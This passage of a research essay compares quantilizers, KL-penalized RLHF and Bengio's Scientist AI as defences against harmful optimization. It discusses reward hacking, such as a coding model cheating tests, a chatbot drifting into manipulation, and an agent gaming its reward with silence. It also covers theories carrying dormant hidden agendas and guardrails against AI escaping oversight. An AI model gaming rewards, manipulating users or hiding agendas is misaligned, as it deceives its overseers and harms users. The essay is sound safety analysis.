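The quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the maximizer in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory had predicted the opposite pattern, because Video Pinball was the only task in which the implicit reward could never be positive.

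Carey suggests that practice might differ from theory because the quantilizers had only a sample of attempts instead of the full base distribution, and because they learned to imitate the best attempts only approximately. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. These small experiments from 2019 are much clearer evidence that quantilizing beats maximizing a bad reward than that it beats imitation.

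### Satisficing and aspirations

MIRI presents the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing, the older idea of accepting any option that reaches a threshold. The important difference is that a quantilizer uses a base distribution. With a threshold of 3, two of the four trading plans are good enough, and a satisficer that picks evenly between them causes the crash half the time. If it picks between them in proportion to their base probabilities instead, it becomes a quantilizer with q = 0.05 and causes the crash once in 50,000 draws. A satisficer without a base distribution might even build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

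Aspiration-based agents aim for a target range instead of a high score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that lets the user specify acceptable average totals for several measurements at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. When there is only one measurement, the agent first picks a candidate action by any method. If the expected total would then be too high, it randomizes between that action and one that leads to a lower total, so that the average stays within the target. It repeats this at every step and adjusts the target as it goes. The algorithm is guaranteed to meet the target if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the environment is accurate.

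There is some freedom in choosing the candidate action, so safety criteria can influence the choice. One criterion is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. Another is to avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues measure this by the highest entropy that any policy could achieve from a state. The simulated mouse was maximizing something close to this when it learned to get past the cat, but here a high value counts against a state. They advise against minimizing such criteria outright and suggest using them to make some actions less likely, partly because a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

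The target itself doesn't limit harm the way a quantilizer's base does, because it constrains only averages of what the user measures. In the trading example, a user might ask for an average gain of exactly 2. Buying well-known stocks every time would meet this target, but so would buying the index fund 998 times out of 999 and causing a crash the other time.

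## A language model held close to its starting distribution

The quantilizer is still mostly a theoretical tool, but companies train chatbots with a closely related method. They start with a language model that has learned to predict human text. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

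The starting model serves as the base distribution, and the ideal result is a reweighted version of it. Chatbots are therefore a practical test of whether matching a reweighted version of a trusted distribution prevents harmful optimization.

### The penalty and its weight

Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

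π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the score of text x, which may be negative, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof works like the one for log reward plus entropy, because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take many steps.

The best policy is thus a base-weighted sampler whose reward is exp(r(x)/β). In this section β is the weight of the penalty, so raising it has the opposite effect from raising the reward exponent. A large β leaves the starting model almost unchanged, and as β approaches 0 the policy becomes a maximizer. One extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. Adding 10 points to every score doesn't change the policy, although it made the plain sampler much less selective.

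Korbak and colleagues argue that RL with this penalty works because it trains the model to match a target distribution. Maximizing reward without the penalty collapses the model onto the top-scoring text, while non-RL methods that match a target distribution do about as well as RL with the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty as opposing the collapse without removing its cause.

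Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing a bad target from failing to match a good one. Better matching helps only with the second problem. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the starting distribution and the reward model scores the worse one higher, the ideal policy will produce the worse one more often.

### A limit on the average

Suppose a chatbot can give an honest answer or a manipulative one. The starting model manipulates once in a million answers, and the reward model mistakenly scores manipulation one point higher. The ideal policy then behaves as follows:

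| Penalty weight β | Manipulative answers | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the chatbot from occasional manipulation to almost constant manipulation. The divergence is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It can't exceed 13.8 nats in this example, because a chatbot that manipulates every time has a divergence equal to the natural logarithm of a million, which is about 13.8.

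Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. Such a limit is much weaker than a quantilizer's. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it was, so its divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a policy that stays within 4.6 nats can make some outputs far more than 100 times as likely, because the KL divergence only averages the logarithms of these ratios. The table shows the most often that a policy could give the bad answer under each limit:

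| Starting probability of the bad answer | Divergence of at most 4.6 nats | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 57% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 38% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 25% | 0.00001% |

If a policy stays within d nats of KL divergence from the starting distribution, it can produce an outcome with starting probability p at most (d + 0.69) / ln(1/p) of the time. Making the bad answer a thousand times rarer at the start lowers the quantilizer's maximum chance of giving it by a factor of a thousand, but lowers the maximum under the KL limit only from 38% to 25%.

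If the scores have a limited range, the ideal policy for a fixed β can make a text more likely than under the starting distribution by a factor of at most exp((highest score − lowest score)/β). With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that maximum is about 22,026. If the scores have no upper limit, the factor has no limit either.

### Rewards with extreme errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the score into the true value of an output and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They proved that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as you like.

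The proof uses a policy that makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the starting model's average score is 1.5, and it scores above t with probability 1/t³. It then scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. If a policy does so once in a hundred answers and otherwise behaves like the starting model, its average score rises by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the starting model. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains more than 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. As the threshold rises, the divergence needed for this gain falls toward zero.

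If the extreme scores are errors, the second policy's average score can rise greatly while its average true value stays about the same, because it still gives ordinary answers 99.999% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law. The formula for the ideal policy can't be used here, because the sum Z is infinite for every β when scores are heavy-tailed.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average true value without limit.

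In tests, two reward models looked light-tailed. In the most informative test, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat scores that were roughly normally distributed. Another test was a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points, which is very little for so large a divergence.

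However, ordinary reward models had already shown overoptimization, in which the true value falls as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are not independent of true value, since the features that fool a reward model may also make an answer worse. If so, light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety.

Capping the reward rules out the extreme case but may introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its reward stops changing beyond some gain or loss, the agent has no incentive to limit losses past that point.

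### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

Even a perfect reweighting is only as trustworthy as the starting model, which imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what an agent can do while staying close to an imitator.

An agent can be close to the imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because it can't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

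Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable theory of how people behave, each written as a program, and gives shorter programs more weight. If one program has predicted people well so far, and an event E has never happened, then a second program can make the same predictions until E happens and then predict that people will do whatever earns nearly the highest reward. The second program has to be longer, by Δ bits, so its prior weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ. But past data can't lower its weight relative to the first program's, because the two have made the same predictions so far.

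The imitator must therefore keep giving some weight to the hypothesis that people will become reward maximizers after E. An agent can wait for E and then start maximizing reward, and this adds about Δ bits of divergence from the imitator over the agent's entire future. If Δ is 20, the hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight, and the added divergence is about 14 nats. The divergence doesn't keep growing after the switch, because the imitator comes to predict what the agent does.

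The penalty is small when E and the reward are easy to describe. It doesn't depend on how safely people have behaved, and more training data raises it only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

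A quantilizer over complete histories would limit how often an agent switches to maximizing, but only relative to the imitator's probability of switching, which could be above zero even if people never switch.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent that started out as the same model wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. A second network scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words).

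With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Shorter turns also left room for more replies, each with its own reward. The agent used much of its budget at the start to become silent, and staying silent used almost none of the rest. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

In paired comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the unmodified model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably farther from real people than from the model that imitates them.

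This supports the part of the theory that says simple, inhuman behavior can require little divergence from an imitator. It doesn't show that the best way to earn reward is generally simple, which the theorem also relies on. The damage was mild and the experiment was small, with three trained agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little.

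Cohen and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible theories assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people being imitated. The imitator then gives zero probability to any action those people never take. But Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it because nobody knew how to compute it efficiently.

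### Tests and repairs since 2025

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest confirmation that exact matching can make a model worse. A language model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the reweighted distribution exactly. The reward came from an AI judge that favored agreeing with the user. With a penalty weight of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7%, which imperfect training can't explain because the researchers did no training.

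They repaired the judge by replacing its scores with correct ones for a sample of answers. When they drew 256 answers from the starting model, the error stayed above 33%, because the starting model rarely gave the wrong answers that the judge overrated. They then drew the sample from a distribution designed to cover any answers a reweighted model might favor. With the same number of corrected scores, the error fell to 2.1%.

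In a second experiment, a model wrote notes on doctors' appointments, and a judge rewarded complete notes. Before training, 1.6% of the model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs. The share was 19.8% after training with a judge revised on ordinary samples, and 1.0% after training with a judge revised on the better-chosen samples. Another AI model, not a physician, decided which vital signs were invented.

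Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, changed the penalty instead. They used the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the new and the old probability of any output. If a policy must stay within a fixed Rényi divergence of the start, the best one usually has the form

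π(x) = π₀(x) × (r(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)) / Z for scores above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise

At α = 2, this is a sampler that weights each output by its starting probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the threshold. As α goes to infinity, the exponent shrinks to zero and the outputs above the threshold keep their relative starting probabilities, which makes the sampler a quantilizer. A higher α therefore gives more protection against extreme scores.

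To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers as high as 10. Under the KL penalty, the model's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training moved the model away from its starting distribution. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, that score was much more stable and typically rose before leveling off. The experiment confirms the mechanism behind catastrophic Goodhart, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward models have heavy tails.

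Designers can also train the reward model to avoid overestimating reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the KL penalty was unnecessary with such a model, while policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much worse without the penalty.

Two other papers describe limits on what the formula for the ideal policy can predict. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a network can't represent the ideal distribution, a small β pushes it toward mode collapse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) studied training in k stages, where the current model becomes the new reference point after each stage. In theory, this should give the same policy as a single stage with a penalty weight of β/k. The two methods got similar scores from the reward model, but training in stages gave a significantly higher true reward.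 The way a model is trained to a given score can therefore affect how much it exploits the reward model's errors.

### Matching rewards in a reasoning model

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the GFlowNet approach to language models that solve math and coding problems. Their target is the starting model reweighted by exp(15 × reward), with rewards first rescaled within each group of eight answers to the same question. They trained toward it with a version of the trajectory-balance loss. To keep training stable on answers of up to 8,000 tokens, they divided the log-probabilities by answer length. They also corrected for training on answers from slightly older versions of the model.

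The FlowRL paper compares FlowRL with three reinforcement learning methods: PPO, GRPO (which scores each answer relative to others in its group) and REINFORCE++. The math results are averages over six benchmarks. The models tested on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, started from a different 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Math, 7 billion parameters | Math, 32 billion parameters | LiveCodeBench |
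|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% |

FlowRL had the best average scores but didn't score highest on every benchmark. On the AMC 2023 math contest, the smaller FlowRL model scored 54.5%, ten points below GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate how varied each method's solutions to AIME contest problems were, and FlowRL's score was nearly twice that of PPO, the most varied of the other methods.

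The FlowRL paper measures accuracy and variety, but not safety. It does not test whether FlowRL exploits errors in a reward less than the other methods do.

FlowRL's target also strongly favors answers with higher rewards. If half the answers in a group are correct, the rescaled rewards are 1 and −1, and reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^30, or about ten trillion. Dividing by length makes the preference even stronger, because for two answers of equal length, a perfect fit to the loss would multiply that exponent by the number of tokens. The variety is therefore almost entirely among answers with the same reward. That is useful for solving problems, but it gives little protection if a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct one.

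A search of preprints from September 2025 onward found no experiment that compared reward hacking under matching and maximizing. The search didn't cover resistance to shutdown, so a test of that may exist.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting model and penalty weight. Apart from the division by length, FlowRL's target is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with a weight of 1/15, so ordinary reinforcement learning with that penalty should in theory reach the same policy. Any difference in safety would have to come from how each method's training falls short of that target.

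Suppose a coding model starts out solving a task honestly 10% of the time, cheating on its tests 1% of the time, and failing the rest of the time. If honest solutions and cheating both earn full reward, a model that matches the target cheats in about 9% of its rewarded attempts, while a maximizer, trained without the penalty, may settle on either approach. If honest solutions earn only 0.8 and cheating earns 1, the maximizer always cheats. The matching model, with a penalty weight of 1/15 and no rescaling of rewards, cheats about twice as often as it solves the task honestly.

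## The Scientist AI's theory generator

People or automated tests judge a chatbot's or coding model's output, so mistakes in that judgment change what the model does. By contrast, the Scientist AI samples theories, and a theory's reward depends only on how simple it is and how well it explains existing data. The first version, from February 2025, relies on a network that samples theories in proportion to this reward. In 2026, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, redesigned the system so that most of its safety case no longer depends on sampling.

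### From theories to answers

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues split the system in two. A theory generator, which they call the world model, produces theories of cause and effect made up of logical statements. Ideally, it samples each theory T with its posterior probability. An inference machine then answers questions. For a question X and a possible answer Y, it estimates

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

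where the sum runs over all theories. It is an average of what the theories imply, weighted by how probable each theory is.

There are far too many theories to add up, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the sum. Developers can train it on examples generated from sampled theories. The proposal compares this with the game of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by learning from synthetic games that followed those rules. Similarly, a short theory can be used to generate as much training data as the developers' computing power allows.

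GFlowNet training is one way to build the theory generator. By early 2025, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in narrow fields. A theory generator can also miss good candidates, as the molecule generator did. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving it every theory human scientists have proposed, so that it at least considers those.

Limited computing power also distorts the weights. To score a theory, the network has to work out what the theory implies about the data. For quantum physics, this takes too much computation except for small physical systems, so the network underestimates how well the theory fits. This favors theories that are practical to use, such as those of chemistry and biology, but it can also hide a danger. If two theories should each have a weight of 50% and the network underestimates the fit of the harder one by a factor of ten, that theory's weight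 falls to 9%, and any warning that follows only from it loses weight too.

### One theory or many

Bengio and colleagues liken Bayesian inference to reward matching, which samples in proportion to reward, and maximum likelihood to reward maximization. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a neural network, looks for an explanation that makes the data as probable as possible. If several explanations do this equally well, the learner loses nothing by believing only one of them, just as a reward maximizer loses nothing by always producing the same one of several tied outputs. A Bayesian learner has to cover all the explanations, as a reward-matching sampler has to cover all the tied outputs.

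The analogy is slightly loose because maximum likelihood also ignores the prior. In the earlier coin example, ten flips are enough for maximum likelihood to prefer the theory that predicts every flip, even though that theory's posterior probability is still 0.1%. The closest counterpart to a reward maximizer is therefore a system that finds the theory with the highest posterior probability and relies on it alone. The comparisons below use "maximizer" in this sense.

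Covering all the theories makes a system cautious only if it averages over them. Suppose theories with a combined posterior of 10% imply that a new pesticide will wipe out a region's bees, and the rest, including the most probable one, imply that it is harmless. A guardrail (a check that can block an action) rejects the pesticide if the estimated risk is above 1%.

| What the guardrail relies on | How often it approves the pesticide |
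|---|---|
| The most probable theory | Always |
| One sampled theory | 90% of the time |
| The average of 20 sampled theories | 12% of the time |
| The exact average over all theories | Never |

If the worrying theories have a combined posterior of only 2%, a guardrail that uses the exact average still rejects the pesticide every time, but one that uses 20 samples approves it 67% of the time. A system that draws one theory and acts on it is therefore only a little more cautious than the maximizer.

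Sampling theories in proportion to the posterior is a convenient way to estimate the average, but one could also draw them from any distribution that covers them all and correct for how often each one comes up. The caution comes from weighting each theory correctly in the answer.

### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers gave one class twice as much weight as another.

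They argue that a system poses the dangers they describe only if it has all three pillars, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control of it. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, is meant to have no goals, and can only report probabilities.

Several design choices are supposed to keep goals from emerging. Training uses a fixed dataset and changes only the network's own parameters, so the system can't improve its score by changing the world. It keeps no memory between queries, so it has nowhere to store a goal or a record of its situation. Each query also has one correct probability, which leaves no room for a hidden preference to choose among equally good answers. Most of these safeguards would work just as well for a maximizer:

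| Safeguard | Would a maximizer trained on the same data have it? |
|---|---|
| Fixed data and no feedback from the world | Yes |
| No memory between queries | Yes |
| Output limited to probabilities | Yes |
| One correct answer per query | Not if theories tie for first place |
| Answers that reflect every plausible theory | No |

If two theories tie, the maximizer can answer from either, and a hidden preference could settle which. Averaging removes this freedom, but training an inference machine to average can itself be a form of maximization. Suppose the theories together give Y a probability of 0.3, and the network earns ln q when Y happens and ln(1 − q) when it doesn't, where q is its answer. Its expected score is

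0.3 × ln q + 0.7 × ln(1 − q)

which is highest at exactly q = 0.3. A network that maximizes this score therefore has one correct answer, and that answer reflects all the theories.

Even the averaged answer isn't unique if a question assumes something impossible, because the conditional probability is zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject questions whose assumptions are contradictory or extremely improbable.

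Sampling wouldn't make up for losing the fixed dataset. Suppose developers score predictors on their accuracy after release. Ordinary predictors are right 90% of the time, and manipulative ones, whose answers make people behave more predictably, are right 99% of the time. Picking the highest scorer always selects a manipulative predictor, and picking between the two kinds in proportion to accuracy still selects one 52% of the time. The 2025 proposal includes a similar warning, that an AI that maximizes its long-term accuracy may have reason to make the world more predictable.

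### Theories with hidden agendas

A theory might explain the data and also contain hidden instructions that serve some goal. For example, it could predict everything accurately except the risks of actions that advance the goal. Bengio and colleagues consider this unlikely because the instructions make the theory longer, and ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The instructions may also worsen its predictions or use computing power that the predictions need.

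The factor of 1,024 applies to a single theory, but there may be many. The following calculation is new. Suppose k theories each add ten bits of hidden instructions to the same honest theory, and all of them fit the data equally well. Together they weigh k/1,024 as much as the honest theory. If there are no other theories, their share of the posterior is:

| Number of theories with an agenda (k) | Combined share |
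|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 8.9% |
| 1,024 | 50% |

There are only 1,024 possible ten-bit additions, so in the last row every one of them encodes an agenda. In general, there are 2^b possible additions of b bits, and each has 1/2^b of the honest theory's weight. If a fraction f of them encode an agenda, their combined weight is f times the honest theory's, however large b is. (A usable prior has to shrink slightly faster than this, or the total over all lengths would be infinite.) So the length penalty alone doesn't make agendas rare, and their combined weight depends on what fraction of the possible additions encode one.

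An agenda that takes 100 specific bits to write down accounts for about one in 10^30 additions, which is rare enough to ignore. But a theory of the world already has to describe many people and organizations with goals, and pointing to one of them might take far fewer bits.

A theory generator that fits the data could still have an agenda that stays dormant until some future event, as in Cohen and colleagues' result about imitators. The extra computing power such an agenda requires might still count against it. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to understand this threat.

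If someone acts on a single theory, the maximizer is safer than the sampler here. The honest theory is the most probable in every row of the table, so the maximizer always returns it. With k = 10, the sampler returns a theory with an agenda about once in 103 draws, and the chance of at least one in 100 draws is 62%. The maximizer loses this advantage if a theory with an agenda is the most probable. If such a theory were one bit shorter than the honest theory, the maximizer would always return it, while the sampler would return it two thirds of the time.

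Averaging over theories also limits the damage that theories with agendas can do. Suppose an honest theory with 99% of the weight puts the risk of an action at 20%, while ten theories with agendas share the other 1% and put the risk at zero. The weighted average is 19.8%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% still blocks the action.

Developers could also raise the posterior to a power. An exponent of 2 reduces each theory with an agenda to about a millionth of the honest theory's weight. But it makes the system overconfident when honest theories disagree, turning probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% into 67%, 17% and 17%.

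### When answers affect the world

One objection to the proposal is that the difference between classifying and acting lies in how people use the output. A network that estimates whether a plan will succeed becomes part of an agent as soon as a program carries out the plans the network rates highest.

Bengio and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a user who repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and has other software, called scaffolding, carry out the answers. If the scaffolding includes new observations in the next query, it also gives the system the memory that its designers left out. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block risky questions and answers, and say the problem also requires laws and treaties.

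Answers can change the world even if no program acts on them. Suppose a bank's depositors follow the Scientist AI's forecasts. If the published probability of failure is below 50%, they leave their money in, and the bank fails 5% of the time. If the probability is higher, they rush to withdraw it, and the bank fails 95% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate once published, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. Choosing between them at random would cause a bank run half the time.

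The 2025 proposal avoids this by asking for the probability assuming that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. If depositors stay calm when there is no forecast, the answer is 5%. Another copy of the system can then check whether publishing the answer would cause harm. The method fails if the assumption contradicts the training data, because the system could then give any answer.

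The proposal also uses sampling to choose experiments. A separate network would propose experiments, with a higher probability for those likely to reveal more about competing theories. Experiments are actions, and dangerous ones can be very informative, so the guardrail has to check them too.

### A generator that nobody has to trust

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the work between a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which estimates how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The design can tolerate some misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator because the estimator evaluates them before they have any effect. This resembles proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

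In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from June 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe how the two parts work together (they call them the Explainer and the Predictor). The generator picks statements that may help answer a question. The estimator decides how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities. For any statement z,

P(Y | X) = P(z | X) × P(Y | X, z) + P(not z | X) × P(Y | X, not z)

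Suppose the question is whether a vaccine shipment will harm patients, and the generator proposes that the batch is contaminated. If the estimator gives contamination a probability of 10%, and harm a probability of 80% with contamination and 1% without it, the overall probability of harm is 8.9%. If the generator had proposed something about the weather instead, a perfectly consistent estimator would still have given 8.9%, because the formula holds for every z.

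In the 2025 design, a generator that sampled worrying theories too rarely would make the average too optimistic. In the 2026 design, the weights come from the estimator, so the generator doesn't have to sample in proportion to anything.

Real estimators aren't perfectly consistent, though. One line of argument might lead to an estimate of 8.9% and another to 3%. If developers trained the generator to get its proposals approved, it would learn to bring up whatever lowered the estimate, which would make it a maximizer that exploits the estimator's mistakes. The training objective in the June paper penalizes inconsistent probabilities, which should leave fewer mistakes to exploit.

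The redesign also changes the training data. Text from the internet records what people wrote, which may be false or serve their own purposes. The developers therefore rewrite "the Earth is flat" as a record that a particular source made this claim at a particular time, a step they call contextualization. If people flooded the internet with the claim, the estimator would learn more about those people without assigning the claim a higher probability. Whenever the data contain a claim, the generator must also include the question of whether it is true. The aim is an estimator that predicts what is probably true instead of imitating people and their goals. For the same reason, the developers don't start from an existing language model when they train the estimator. The June paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm.

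Fornasiere and colleagues also say that the new system has no drive to run experiments. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them without running an experiment to decide between them.

### Training that ignores consequences

The estimator starts as a random network without coherent goals, and the posterior it is supposed to learn has no goals either. But the estimator might develop a goal during training. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence invariance, which informally means that training never rewards or selects an estimator for the effects of its answers.

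The Scientist AI's design rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out choosing among saved versions of the network by their accuracy after release, because an answer can become accurate by changing the world. The estimator can still learn to predict consequences. Training may penalize it for wrongly predicting a disaster but not for causing one. Later events can become data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

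The requirement covers only a single training run, so a company that kept developing the designs its customers liked best would still be selecting for consequences across runs.

Formally, training is consequence-invariant if relabeling future events in an estimator before an update has the same effect as relabeling them afterward, for every relabeling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems concern rules whose choices change when rewards are swapped among outcomes. A consequence-invariant training process has no rewards on future outcomes to swap.

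Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. Up and down are interchangeable, so if an invariant estimator's forecasts push the number upward at −3, they must push it downward equally hard at +3. The estimator therefore can't steer the number toward +5 from both −3 and +3, because that would take an upward push at both. It could still steer the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the protection is stronger when there are more such symmetries.

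The posterior is provably consequence-invariant. An estimator that answers 50% to every question is also consequence-invariant, so invariance doesn't guarantee useful or accurate answers. Invariance also doesn't require proportional sampling, since training a system to find the single most probable theory for a fixed dataset could satisfy the informal requirement.

### The theorem of June 2026

The safety theorem concerns a harmful event H that the designers specify, such as an AI escaping human oversight. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the estimator to compare the probability of H if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least α. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so doubling a small probability raises them by about 0.7, whether it goes from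 1% to 2% or from one in a million to two in a million.

Bengio and colleagues call an estimator dangerous if using it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit in total, compared with never answering. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this judgment. They then sort all possible estimators into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

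probability that the estimator is dangerous ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability.

The proof only adds up the bands, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward dangerous estimators, so it could favor them only by accident. They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, an estimator guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each mistake has a 1% probability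 and the mistakes are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

According to the paper, the 1% is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But assuming independence makes an enormous difference to the example. Suppose one estimator in a million has a single flaw that makes it underrate psychological harm. That flaw would cause all 10,000 mistakes, so at least one estimator in a million would be dangerous. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous estimators may not be so rare if harmful errors coincide with common ways for networks to differ.

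Another difficulty, which the paper doesn't discuss, arises with an estimator that answers 50% to every question. It predicts the same risk whether an answer is released or withheld, so the guardrail approves everything for any α above zero. If the chatbot would do serious harm when unchecked, this estimator is dangerous. A band made up mostly of such estimators would push R close to 1. Nobody would deploy such an estimator, but the main theorem uses the worst band. A sharper bound in the appendix reduces the problem by weighting each band by how likely training is to produce an estimator in it.

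We can't calculate C or R directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous estimators in one band, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

A simpler result doesn't need C or R. With enough computing power, the estimator should approach the posterior, and using it then becomes as safe as using the posterior behind the guardrail. This assumes that the posterior is safe over a whole deployment, which doesn't follow from limiting each answer separately. Suppose each of 1,000 released answers raises the log-odds of H by just under 0.01, and the increases add up. If H is a harm with an initial probability of one in a million, its probability rises to about 2%. Quantilizing each action separately leaves the same kind of gap.

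### What the safety case leaves out

The June paper covers only dangers from the estimator's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, and groups of interacting estimators. They also assume that nobody has manipulated the prior or the data. The posterior can still be wrong about a hazard if the data contain too little evidence of it.

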